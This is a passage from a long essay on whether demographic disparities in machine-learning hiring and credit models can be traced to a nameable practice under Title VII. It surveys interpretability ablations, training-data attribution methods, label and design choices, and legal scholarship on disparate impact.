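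In 2024, Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues built circuits out of these internal features. They also added a method called SHIFT, in which a person examines what each feature in the circuit responds to and disables those that should be irrelevant. They tested it on a classifier that sorted short biographies by profession. Its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. After they disabled the features that a person judged to be about gender, the classifier became much better at recognising female professors and male nurses. SHIFT needs a person to judge what is relevant, as does the 2017 method that Datta and colleagues used to find proxies inside a program. This is attractive to a court because somebody has to state what the part does and why it should not count.

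### Hiring and admissions decisions

The best evidence about hiring comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. These gaps also count as disparities, because Title VII protects white and male applicants too.

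Asking the models for their reasons did not help. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then looked for a direction. A layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black people and texts about white people produce points that differ, on average, along one line through that space, the line is a race direction. They found it by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, scaling the result and repeating this at each layer. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation v with

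v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The sum runs over the race and gender directions. For each direction u, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation nearly unchanged.

The edit brought the gaps in four open models below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap with Meta's company description was 11 points before the edit. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. A cruder version that erased the directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

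In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, signalled Black applicants, while Georgetown and Emory signalled white ones. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, and the same edit shrank that gap too, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. This test addresses a weakness of the feature view, which requires someone to name a family of proxies and defend its limits. Here, names and colleges seem to act through the same internal direction.

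Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got a more mixed result with smaller models. They invented applicants with random qualifications and names that suggested a race, and asked each model for a yes or no. They then searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions whose contents they could copy from one applicant's run to another's:

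H′ = P⊥ H(target) + P H(source)

P picks out the part of the activation H that lies in the subspace, and P⊥ picks out the rest. In about 85% of test pairs in Gemma 2B, copying the subspace part at the best layer had the same result as changing the name. The table gives that model's acceptance rates before and after two changes. One replaces each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races, and the other deletes the subspace.

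| Task and change | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, unchanged | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Admissions, averaged | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Admissions, deleted | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Hiring, unchanged | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Hiring, averaged | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Hiring, deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the admissions task, white applicants led Black applicants by about 12 points before averaging and trailed them by about 5 points afterward. Deleting the subspace worked even better for admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Rejecting everyone earns a perfect score on Nguyen and Tan's measure of bias, which is a good reason to check acceptance rates as well. Deleting a random subspace of the same size also made the model reject everyone, so the collapse reflects general damage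 to the model and is not evidence about race.

The subspace blamed for the disparity was large, with 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. The subspace from the admissions task also reduced bias in hiring, but it depended on how the application was laid out. When Nguyen and Tan rewrote the admissions profiles as bulleted lists, averaging cut acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less. In Llama 3.2 3B, they reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

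These experiments come closer to real decisions than most, though neither involved an employer's own applicants or a full job description. They also change only the cue to race or gender, so they would miss a disparity that comes from employment gaps. An analyst could look for the part of the network that responds to those gaps, but it would be simpler to name the gaps as the cause.

### What else changes when a part is disabled

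Most other experiments use tasks further from a decision about a person. The most carefully controlled of these, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026), uses images, not text. It examined a model that matches pictures to descriptions, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The model recognised 37.2% of male doctors but only 13.4% of female doctors, and labelled 78.2% of the women as nurses.

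The researchers selected four of the model's 384 attention heads whose output lined up with words for gender, and replaced each head's output with its average. Recognition of female doctors rose to 29.6%. Recognition of male doctors rose by less, to 38.3%, so the gap fell from about 24 points to 9. One head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the drop in their measure of gender bias among doctors. Over all the biased occupations, that measure fell only from 0.381 to 0.362. Doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average.

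The random control makes it unlikely that disabling any four heads would have had the same effect. However, the comparison slightly favours the selected heads, because Yasser and colleagues had tried many selection thresholds and kept the pair that reduced bias most on the same photographs. Disabling the selected heads raised overall accuracy slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%, but made the model 5.4 points worse at recognising nurses. The same procedure failed for age. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and disabling the three heads selected for age did not improve recognition of the older guards.

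The medical evidence concerns guesses about patients, not their treatment. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) gave three language models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's race through language or country of origin, and asked for the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers found neurons associated with each group and set their activations to strongly negative values.

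Targeting neurons linked to explicit racial terms removed the most common wrong answer in all three models. Targeting neurons linked to countries and languages had less effect, even where those neurons had been more active. At the gentlest setting, Qwen2.5-7B corrected all of the errors tested and Mistral-7B corrected 75%, but these errors numbered only 27 and 16 sentences, respectively. At the strongest setting, Qwen gave an answer outside the listed races in 63% of cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that racial cues are spread over many units and that a small set of neurons cannot fully explain or control the bias. They did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis.

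An employer might object that a model needs some knowledge of demographics, for instance to handle names from many cultures. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether one can remove a stereotype and keep that knowledge. They asked Gemma-2-9B to attach a race or gender label to each of 41 occupations, measured how far its answers were from an even spread, and separately tested its ability to classify names. Disabling selected internal features reduced racial skew by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, skew fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%.

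So the two can be separated to some extent, but the averages hide differences between occupations. The racial skew shrank for engineers and developers but grew for janitors and carpenters. When Shan and Mueller used the same method on the education level the model expected for each job, the bias rose by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost everything. A method that chose features by correlation cut that bias by about 31% but slightly increased the racial skew. All of these results concern labels for occupations and involve no applicants.

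Chandna and colleagues found more collateral damage. They studied how GPT-2 and Llama-2 completed sentences such as "Afghan people are so", using a fast approximation to patching that scores every connection in the network at once. The comparison sentence replaced "Afghan" with "Emirati", a nationality for which the models had shown no bias. Disrupting the highest-scoring connections reduced bias by 1% to 71% in 11 of 12 tests and increased it in the other. Disrupting them also made the smallest model up to 22.6% worse at judging whether sentences are grammatical and up to 20.4% worse at recognising names of people and places. Llama-2's performance fell much less.

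They then trained the models further on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality. The bias did not change, but a noticeably different set of connections ranked as most important. A claimant who had named the original connections could find, after a routine update, that the disparity remained but those connections no longer explained it.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) report the largest reductions in a bias score, in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. Each test question describes two people without saying which of them did something, then asks who did it. The correct answer is "unknown", and a bias score of 0 means the model's answers don't lean towards stereotypes. They used gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, then set those neurons to zero.

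| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | Knowledge tests before | Knowledge tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The model that improved most on bias also lost most on knowledge. Part of the improvement may even come from that loss, since a model that has become worse at answering questions could choose "unknown" more often and get a better bias score. The neurons also varied by language, and those for any two of the four languages overlapped by 7% to 31%. A neuron that explains stereotyped answers in English may be irrelevant to an application written in Filipino.

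These experiments show that disabling a part of a model can change how it treats different groups. Only Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the gaps between groups in simulated interview decisions with little loss of performance in all the models they edited, and they did it by adjusting directions at every layer. Their "part" is a pattern that runs through the whole network, so it is harder to point to than a single attention head but perhaps easier to describe to a judge.

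### Whether such a part could be a practice

The best argument for treating an internal part as a practice starts from that result. The race direction affects every applicant whom the model scores, as Duke Power's diploma rule did. An analyst can disable it, keep everything else the same and measure the change in interview rates, which is better proof of causation than most claimants have had. The employer could stop using it without giving up the model. Under Title VII, a claimant must show that the employer "uses" a particular practice, and that word does not obviously require the employer to have designed it. The bank in *Watson* had never decided how its supervisors should weigh one candidate against another, yet the Court allowed a challenge to the outcome.

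The main objection is that nobody chose the part, and the employer probably doesn't know it exists. *Watson* only partly answers this objection, because the bank did choose to leave promotions to its supervisors. By analogy, the employer's practice is to rely on the model, and the direction is evidence of how that practice works.

An employer that learns about the part and keeps running the model unchanged is in a different position, because it has then chosen to keep the part. But this reply applies only if someone has examined the inside of the model. Patching requires the weights, which a rejected applicant does not have and an employer using a vendor's model may not have either. If courts came to expect claimants to name internal parts, the specific-practice requirement would be hardest to meet for those with the least access to the model.

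The second step of the case is also difficult, because an employer cannot sensibly show that the fourth head in a network's last layer is job related. It can only defend what the head does. A claimant would therefore do better to name the function, such as "adjusting scores according to the race suggested by a name", and to offer the patching results as proof that the model performs it. An employer could plausibly defend some functions. The internal features that Shan and Mueller disabled responded mostly to formal and technical language, and an employer might well argue that a job requires such language. Adjusting scores by inferred race has no such defence, but it is also hardly a neutral practice. It looks more like disparate treatment, for which a claimant would normally have to prove intent.

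The claim that nobody chose the part may be too simple. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared language models before and after alignment training, in which developers teach a model how to behave. In hiring decisions, this training shifted the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and shifted those of race and gender in favour of Black and female candidates. Developers did not pick those representations, but they did decide to run the training and what to reward in it. A claimant could name that decision as the practice and use the altered representations to show its effect.

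## The view that the cause lies in the training data and design choices

People choose the records a network learns from, the result it has to predict and how complex it may be, although nobody designs a race direction inside it. On this view, a practice is something people decide, so the cause of a disparity should be sought in how the model was made. The cases give this some support, since Duke Power adopted its diploma rule and the bank in *Watson* chose to leave promotions to its supervisors.

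To test this view, researchers can use data attribution to estimate how a model would behave if particular training examples were removed or reweighted. They can also rebuild the model with one design choice changed and measure the disparity again.

### The influence of one training example

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a disparity is to delete the example, retrain the model and see how the disparity changes. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from a single training run. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017.

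Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise R, the average loss over n examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures the model's error on example z. At the minimum, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. If the analyst gives z a little extra weight, ε, the minimum moves to a point where

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this condition shows that the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) for each unit of ε, where H is the Hessian, a table of the curvatures of the average loss. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n. If D is the disparity, then

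Change in D ≈ (1/n) × ∇D(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the direction in which the error on z grows fastest. Without z, the parameters can move that way. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, gives the actual movement, which is small where the average loss curves steeply because moving there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The gradient ∇D measures how the disparity changes as the parameters move, and the factor 1/n appears because z is one of n examples. A negative result means the disparity would shrink without z.

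Suppose a model has one parameter, a penalty for employment gaps, and training sets it to the average penalty in 1,000 past hiring decisions. The average is 1 point, but one manager made 200 of the decisions and deducted 3 points in each. Each point of penalty adds 20 percentage points to the disparity. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the loss gradient for one of this manager's decisions is 1 − 3 = −2. Removing that decision changes the disparity by about 20 × (−2) / 1,000 = −0.04 percentage points.

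The formula is hard to apply to selection rates because it requires a disparity that changes smoothly. In the two-feature model, a slight change to either weight alters nobody's result, so ∇D is zero and no training example appears to affect the disparity. Analysts usually substitute a smoother measure, such as the gap in average scores, which again leaves out the threshold.

### Tracing bias to documents and records

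An early success involved word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) measured how much more closely science words were associated with male words than arts words were. They then estimated how removing each article from 20 years of the *New York Times* would change this measure.

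To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained the embeddings several times. The predicted and actual changes in bias agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every configuration. Removing articles the method had picked out changed the bias significantly for 38 of 40 sets, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. In the *New York Times* embeddings, removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the association.

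Many of the influential articles were unsurprising, such as obituaries of male scientists and a list of almost exclusively male scientists elected to an academy. But the small number needed also reflects a weakness in the measure, which is sensitive to rare words like "astronomy" and "hers". The newspaper did nothing wrong by publishing an accurate obituary. If any practice was open to challenge, it was using those articles to train a model for another purpose.

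Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, came closer to a selection rate. Their system, Gopher, searches for groups of training records that a short description can identify. It measures a group's responsibility as the proportion of the disparity that disappears when the model is retrained without that group:

Responsibility = (original disparity − disparity after removal) / original disparity

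A model trained on German credit records predicted good risk more often for customers aged 45 or over than for younger ones. Women in the older group made up 5% of the training data. Removing their records reduced the disparity by 55.2%, because most were labelled low risk.

"The records of women aged 45 or over" is easier to plead than a list of row numbers, but Gopher did not find that those records were false. A model trained on accurate records of creditworthy women may have a disparity that deleting those records would reduce. It would still be odd to call including them the offending practice. The result is better treated as a reason to check the records for errors.

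The ranking also depends on a preference for small groups. Removing all married people from the American census records used to predict income would have eliminated almost all of the disparity between men and women. Gopher did not list married people among its top explanations, because they made up about 47% of the data.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used datamodels, which predict a trained model's output directly from the list of examples in its training set. In the simplest version, each example has a coefficient, and the prediction is the sum of the coefficients of the examples included. Jain and colleagues averaged the coefficients within each group and removed the examples that most harmed the groups with the worst results.

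One test of removing harmful training data used photographs of celebrities, which a model had to classify as old or young. The training set had too few old women and young men, so the model used gender as a clue to age. Removing the harmful photographs raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 56.7% to 75.6%. Balancing the groups by discarding photographs raised it to 68.5% and removed more than twice as many photographs. However, these figures measure accuracy, and a model can be equally accurate for two groups while selecting them at very different rates.

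More recent work examines both groups and individuals. *IFFair* (2025) adds up each training example's influence on the members of each group and reweights the training data accordingly. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) tests whether correcting biased labels in the training data would change one person's prediction. In its experiments, influence functions were less effective for this purpose and too slow.

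### Why the effects do not simply add up

In the penalty example, a claimant would more naturally blame all 200 of the severe manager's decisions than a single record. Adding their separate influences gives a reduction in the disparity of 200 × 0.04, or 8 percentage points. But the other 800 decisions average half a point, so retraining without the manager's records would halve the penalty and reduce the disparity by 10 percentage points. The sum is too small because each remaining decision counts for more as the manager's decisions are removed.

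Similar examples cause another problem. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that adding two near-duplicates has roughly the same effect as adding one, even though each looks influential by itself. They add a term for pairs of examples in a group S:

Change in D ≈ (1/n) ∇Dᵀu + (1/2n²) uᵀH_D u

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L over the examples in S, and H_D is the curvature of D. The second term captures how the examples interact when D responds nonlinearly. It would not help in the severe manager example, because the disparity there rises linearly with the penalty.

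Heo and colleagues tested the formula on six combinations of data and model, using groups of similar examples, whose effects are especially hard to estimate. They removed each group, retrained from scratch, and measured how well the predicted ranking of effects correlated with the actual one, with 1 being a perfect match. With the usual sum, the correlation was high on simple problems but close to zero on harder ones. Adding the new term improved it in every case, by up to 0.67.

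The original formula has a more basic problem with large neural networks, because training rarely stops at an exact minimum and the Hessian is too large to invert. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the formula by going backwards through the training run, step by step, and adding up how each example's weight affected the final result. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training set and retrained the classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

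Calculating one result takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This used to be a serious obstacle to studying thousands of predictions, but a disparity in average scores is a single quantity, so it should need only one calculation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of predictions, which would include the average for one group minus the average for another. *GUILD* (2026) already uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots.

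The accuracy figures are impressive, but they come from removing random examples and predicting test error. A claimant would want to remove related records, such as one manager's decisions, and predict a gap between groups. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the share removed approaches 20%, which is the severe manager's share. An analyst can use the influence estimate to pick a suspicious group, but the best evidence comes from removing that group and retraining the model.

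### Choosing what to predict

The best-known case of a disparity traced to a design choice comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial score that hospitals used to find patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital they worked with automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

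The developers had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for illness. But because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The model predicted these lower costs correctly and therefore gave Black patients lower scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. For this calculation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those near the threshold were equally sick. In a separate test of changing what the model predicted, they trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk patients when the models predicted total cost and 26.7% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

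A comparison of selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the score selected them more often than white patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared patients with similar needs. A claimant with a similar complaint about hiring would have to show that the model selected equally qualified applicants from one group less often.

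Even so, the choice of label (the recorded result that a model learns to predict) is the clearest success in this literature. Someone chose cost as the label, and a judge can understand that choice without knowing anything about the model's parameters. The label also enters the training process in one place, so the researchers could replace it, keep the same patients and inputs, and measure what happened. The new model's parameters would all be different because the label's effects were spread throughout the model, but the choice of label was still separable as a decision.

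Access to the right data mattered just as much. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's inputs, its objective, its scores and the patients' later health, so they could compare the label with what it was supposed to represent. Employers often lack equivalent data because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. A small sample may sometimes be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports identifying the least biased of three labels in a similar data set from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records.

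The label's effect depends partly on the other design choices. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health care case to examine which inputs a model should have when its label is a poor substitute for the real outcome. Adding an input can improve predictions of cost while making predictions of illness worse. A critic might therefore blame the label while the developer blames the inputs, and both could be partly right.

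This case also fits the second step of a Title VII claim better than most. An employer that trains a model on past managers' ratings has to explain why those ratings measure performance, and courts are familiar with that kind of question.

### Flexibility, missing information and small samples

Developers also choose the type of model. In a 2022 paper, summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Andreas Fuster and colleagues used American mortgage data to study the move from traditional underwriting models to machine learning. They found that machine learning increased the disparity in credit outcomes both between and within racial and ethnic groups. They attributed the increase mainly to the new model's greater flexibility in relating permitted inputs to default, rather than to any ability to work out applicants' race from other inputs.

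A logistic regression might treat a given amount of debt the same way for everyone, while a flexible model could penalise it only for applicants with short credit histories. If that combination is more common in one group, the group's approval rate may fall even though neither debt nor credit history is a close proxy for race. The cause would then be the switch to a flexible model, since no single input accounts for the drop.

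That claim depends on what the model replaced. Aldridge and Krawciw also describe research by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, who found that algorithmic lenders had smaller racial disparities in interest rates than traditional lenders, though the disparities remained significant. So a lender might reduce its disparity by adopting an algorithm, then increase it by choosing a more flexible one. The effect of deciding to use machine learning is therefore unclear unless we specify both the model and what it replaced.

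Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, connect differences in error rates to particular decisions. They prove that the difference between two groups can be written as

Difference = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

N is noise, the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. B is statistical bias, the extra error of the model's typical prediction compared with the best possible one. V is variance, the error caused by predictions changing from one training sample to another.

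Suppose a model is wrong about 24% of Group 2's applicants and 16% of Group 1's, and variance accounts for 6 points of the 8-point gap. The developer probably has too few examples from Group 2 and could collect more. If noise were the main source, more examples would not help. The inputs would contain too little information about Group 2, so the developer would need to ask applicants for different information. A large difference in bias would suggest that the type of model suits one group better than the other.

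This makes the method attractive to anyone looking for a decision to challenge. But noise and bias are hard to estimate separately when a model has many inputs, and the method divides differences in error, not differences in selection rates. It also assumes the labels are correct. In the health care case, the models predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so there would have been almost no difference in error to divide. Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis.

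### Changing many decisions at once

An experiment that changes one decision holds all the others at particular settings. In the two-feature model, suppose the developer counted parental leave as an employment gap. No longer counting it would raise the share of Group 2 with no gap from 50% to 65% and leave Group 1 at 80%. The developer could also lower the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, so that applicants need only one of the two features. For simplicity, the weights stay the same.

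| | Parental leave counts as a gap | Parental leave does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants need both features | 30 points | 21 points |
| Applicants need either feature | 15 points | 9 points |

The leave policy accounts for 9 points under the strict threshold and 6 under the lenient one. The threshold accounts for 15 or 12 points, depending on the leave policy. Design choices therefore interact as features do, and the Shapley value could divide their joint effect in the same way, giving 7.5 points to the leave policy and 13.5 to the threshold.

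A multiverse analysis fills in such a table for every reasonable combination of choices. Ten yes-or-no decisions require training 1,024 models. The analyst can see whether one decision increases the disparity in almost all combinations or only in a few unusual ones. Here, changing parental leave reduces the gap in both rows, so the claim that it contributed does not depend on the threshold, though the size of its contribution does.

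Jan Simson, Florian Pfisterer and Christoph Kern (2024) applied the method in *One Model Many Scores* to models that predicted whether people had public health insurance. They varied decisions about evaluation, such as which people to count, as well as decisions about training. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending on the evaluation. An employer could therefore choose an evaluation that makes its model look fair, and a claimant could choose one that makes it look unfair. Publishing the whole table of results makes both harder, but someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable enough to include.

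### Training runs that differ only by chance

Some of the variation is random rather than the result of a decision. Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another.

Brunet and colleagues found that the association between gender and science in the *New York Times* embeddings averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.124 between runs. In embeddings trained on a simplified version of Wikipedia, it averaged 0.957, with a standard deviation of 0.150. Removing a typical article had too small an effect to detect against this variation, so the researchers removed whole sets of articles and retrained repeatedly.

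Researchers have found similar instability in measures of group fairness. Prakhar Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of it to the order of the training examples, which had an especially large effect on under-represented groups. Shangshu Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, found differences of up to 12.6% even between runs that used the same seed, because software and hardware also add randomness.

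Suppose 20 runs with identical data and settings produce an average gap of 10 percentage points, but the employer uses a model from a run with a gap of 16. The design choices may explain the average gap, but they do not explain the additional 6 points in this model. The employer chose to use it, perhaps without measuring the gap, but that was a decision about the finished model. Equally accurate models with smaller gaps are more relevant to finding an alternative than to identifying a cause.

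Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between asking how removing some training data would change the average result of many new training runs and asking how it would have changed one particular model if every random choice had stayed the same. A rejected applicant needs the answer to the second question, because a particular model rejected them. MAGIC can provide it, but only to someone with the original data, code and seed. The answer to the first question is better evidence that a developer's decision tends to cause disparities and would do so again the next time they trained a model.

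### Data that the employer did not choose

The most serious objection to this view is that many employers choose neither the training data nor the design. They buy a finished tool from a vendor, which may have built it on a language model that another company trained on text from the internet. The employer "uses" the tool, as section 2000e-2(k) requires, but it is less natural to say that the employer uses a web page that somebody else collected years earlier.

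*Griggs* provides a partial answer. Just as Duke Power was responsible for relying on diplomas, an employer may be responsible for relying on a score fitted to unequal records. But this argument concerns the use of the score, so the claimant is again treating the whole model as the practice. The training data then help explain why the model produces a disparity, and a claimant may not need to explain that. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin similarly treated the allegations about biased training data as support for a claim against the screening tools.

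Developers who inherit data can still make choices about how to interpret it. Pradhan and colleagues report that the census records they used gave household income for married people, although researchers commonly treat it as a person's own earnings. Since most of the married people in the data were men, this made men look more likely to earn a high income. A developer who trained a model on those records would not be responsible for how the survey recorded income. But treating household income as one person's earnings would be the developer's choice, and a claimant could name that choice without blaming anyone for the survey.

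The objection is weakest when the employer supplies the data or the label. If an employer trains a model on its own past hiring decisions, or tells a vendor to predict its managers' ratings, that choice is as much the employer's practice as a written test would be. If a vendor made the choice, the vendor is the more natural defendant, as Workday and SafeRent were, provided that the applicable law covers it. If the developer of a general-purpose language model made the choice, long before anyone thought of using the model to screen applicants, the claimant would do better to identify the employer's decision to use that model for hiring as the challenged practice.

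## The view that an end-to-end model contains no specific practice

A claimant who has examined features, pathways, internal parts and design choices may find that none of them accounts for a disparity on its own. Better tools might help, but on this view the claimant is wrong to assume that a single part must be responsible, because end-to-end training adjusts all of a network's parameters together.

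An employer would not necessarily benefit if an end-to-end model contains no specific practice. The claimant could treat the whole model as one practice under Title VII's inseparability exception, but a court would need to know what counts as proof of inseparability.

### What legal scholars think does not fit

Many legal scholars believe that disparate impact law is poorly suited to learned models. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) come closest to saying that there is no practice to name. They describe discrimination by an algorithm as almost always an unintentional "emergent property" of the algorithm's use, which makes the source hard to identify or explain to a court. But their main worry is the second step of a case, where an employer can justify a practice that predicts job performance. Data mining searches for exactly such predictors, so Title VII "would appear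 to bless its use".

*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, given to the EEOC in 2015, assumes the first step and adds a problem with the third. A court that can see a disparity but not the mechanism behind it is unlikely to find that the employer refused an alternative practice that nobody can identify.

Pauline Kim is more concerned with causation. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim 2017) starts from the law professor Michael Selmi's 2006 observation that the practices in the early cases were easy to identify, raised no difficult causal question and had clear rationales. She argues that most data models lack all of these features, which makes the traditional doctrine "a poor fit". One study found that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed in their jobs longer. A model could use that fact, and the employer could call it job related, without anyone knowing why it held.

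Kim writes that claimants would need the model and its training data to find the source of a bias. They would have to establish how the data was collected, which populations it covered and whether the records contained errors. She calls these obstacles "insurmountable" and would instead make the employer prove that the model is valid. Because it is hard to isolate the effect of one variable, she would often treat an algorithm as a single whole. She would also let employers defend themselves by showing that their selection process as a whole produced no disparity, a defence rejected in *Teal*.

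Selmi (2022) is less pessimistic than she is, arguing that disparate impact gives courts an adequate way to review algorithms, including those whose workings nobody can see.

*A Title VII Dead End?* (Burris, 2022) examines software that flags employees who might leak data or waste time. Burris found that the software posed no special difficulty at the first step. The dead end comes at the third step, where the employee must propose a less discriminatory alternative and show that the employer knew about it and refused it. The employee can't say what to change because the training procedure sets the weights. Burris would make employers liable for negligent use of the technology.

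Others want to adapt the doctrine. Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, says that opacity makes causation hard to prove, and proposes treating the whole system as the practice where that is warranted. Scherer and colleagues would replace rigid tests of statistical significance with flexible tests of reasonableness, because significance tests have little practical value with very large data sets. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, written as the opinion of an imaginary court, is slightly more optimistic than Barocas and Selbst about models that predict well but have a disparate impact.

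This literature supports the view less than its language suggests. Most of these writers describe a cause that is hard to find, or a later step in a legal case that is hard to win. Better access and tools would help with a hidden cause, but not if there is no separate cause to find. The argument that no such cause exists depends on how the parts of a model combine.

### When causes interact

Geneticists had this argument long before anyone trained a large network. Lewontin (1974) thought the dispute over nature and nurture had confused two problems. Doctors can sometimes separate patients whose illness has a genetic cause from those whose illness has another cause. But everyone's body develops through genes and surroundings acting together, so sorting people can't separate the effects of the two. He compared this to two people building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each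 laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall each built.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted interacting causes, which have no separate shares in their effect, with forces in Newtonian physics. Forces add up, so it makes sense to ask how much of an object's acceleration each one supplied.

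The two-feature model has the same difficulty. A group's selection rate is the share with A (no employment gap) multiplied by the share with B (a referral), like the area of a rectangle, and nobody can say how much of an area comes from its width. But a disparity is the difference between two areas, which is easier to divide:

Gap = (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.60 + 0.50 × (0.75 − 0.60) + (0.80 − 0.50) × (0.75 − 0.60)

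Employment gaps alone would produce a disparity of 18 percentage points, and referrals alone would produce 7.5. The remaining 4.5 points arise only because Group 2 is behind on both. The Shapley value splits these points evenly, but that is a convention, and nothing in the model would prove a different split wrong. Any split leaves employment gaps responsible for at least 18 points, so a claimant who only has to prove a cause does not need the convention.

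The joint part can be much larger. If the analyst drops requirements instead of equalising rates, dropping A alone cuts the gap by 15 points and dropping B alone cuts nothing, so half of the gap depends on both. The number of possible joint terms also grows quickly with the number of parts. Two parts have one, ten have 1,013, and the 144 attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 have more than 10⁴³. If most of a disparity is in joint terms, each part's share depends mostly on the convention used to divide them.

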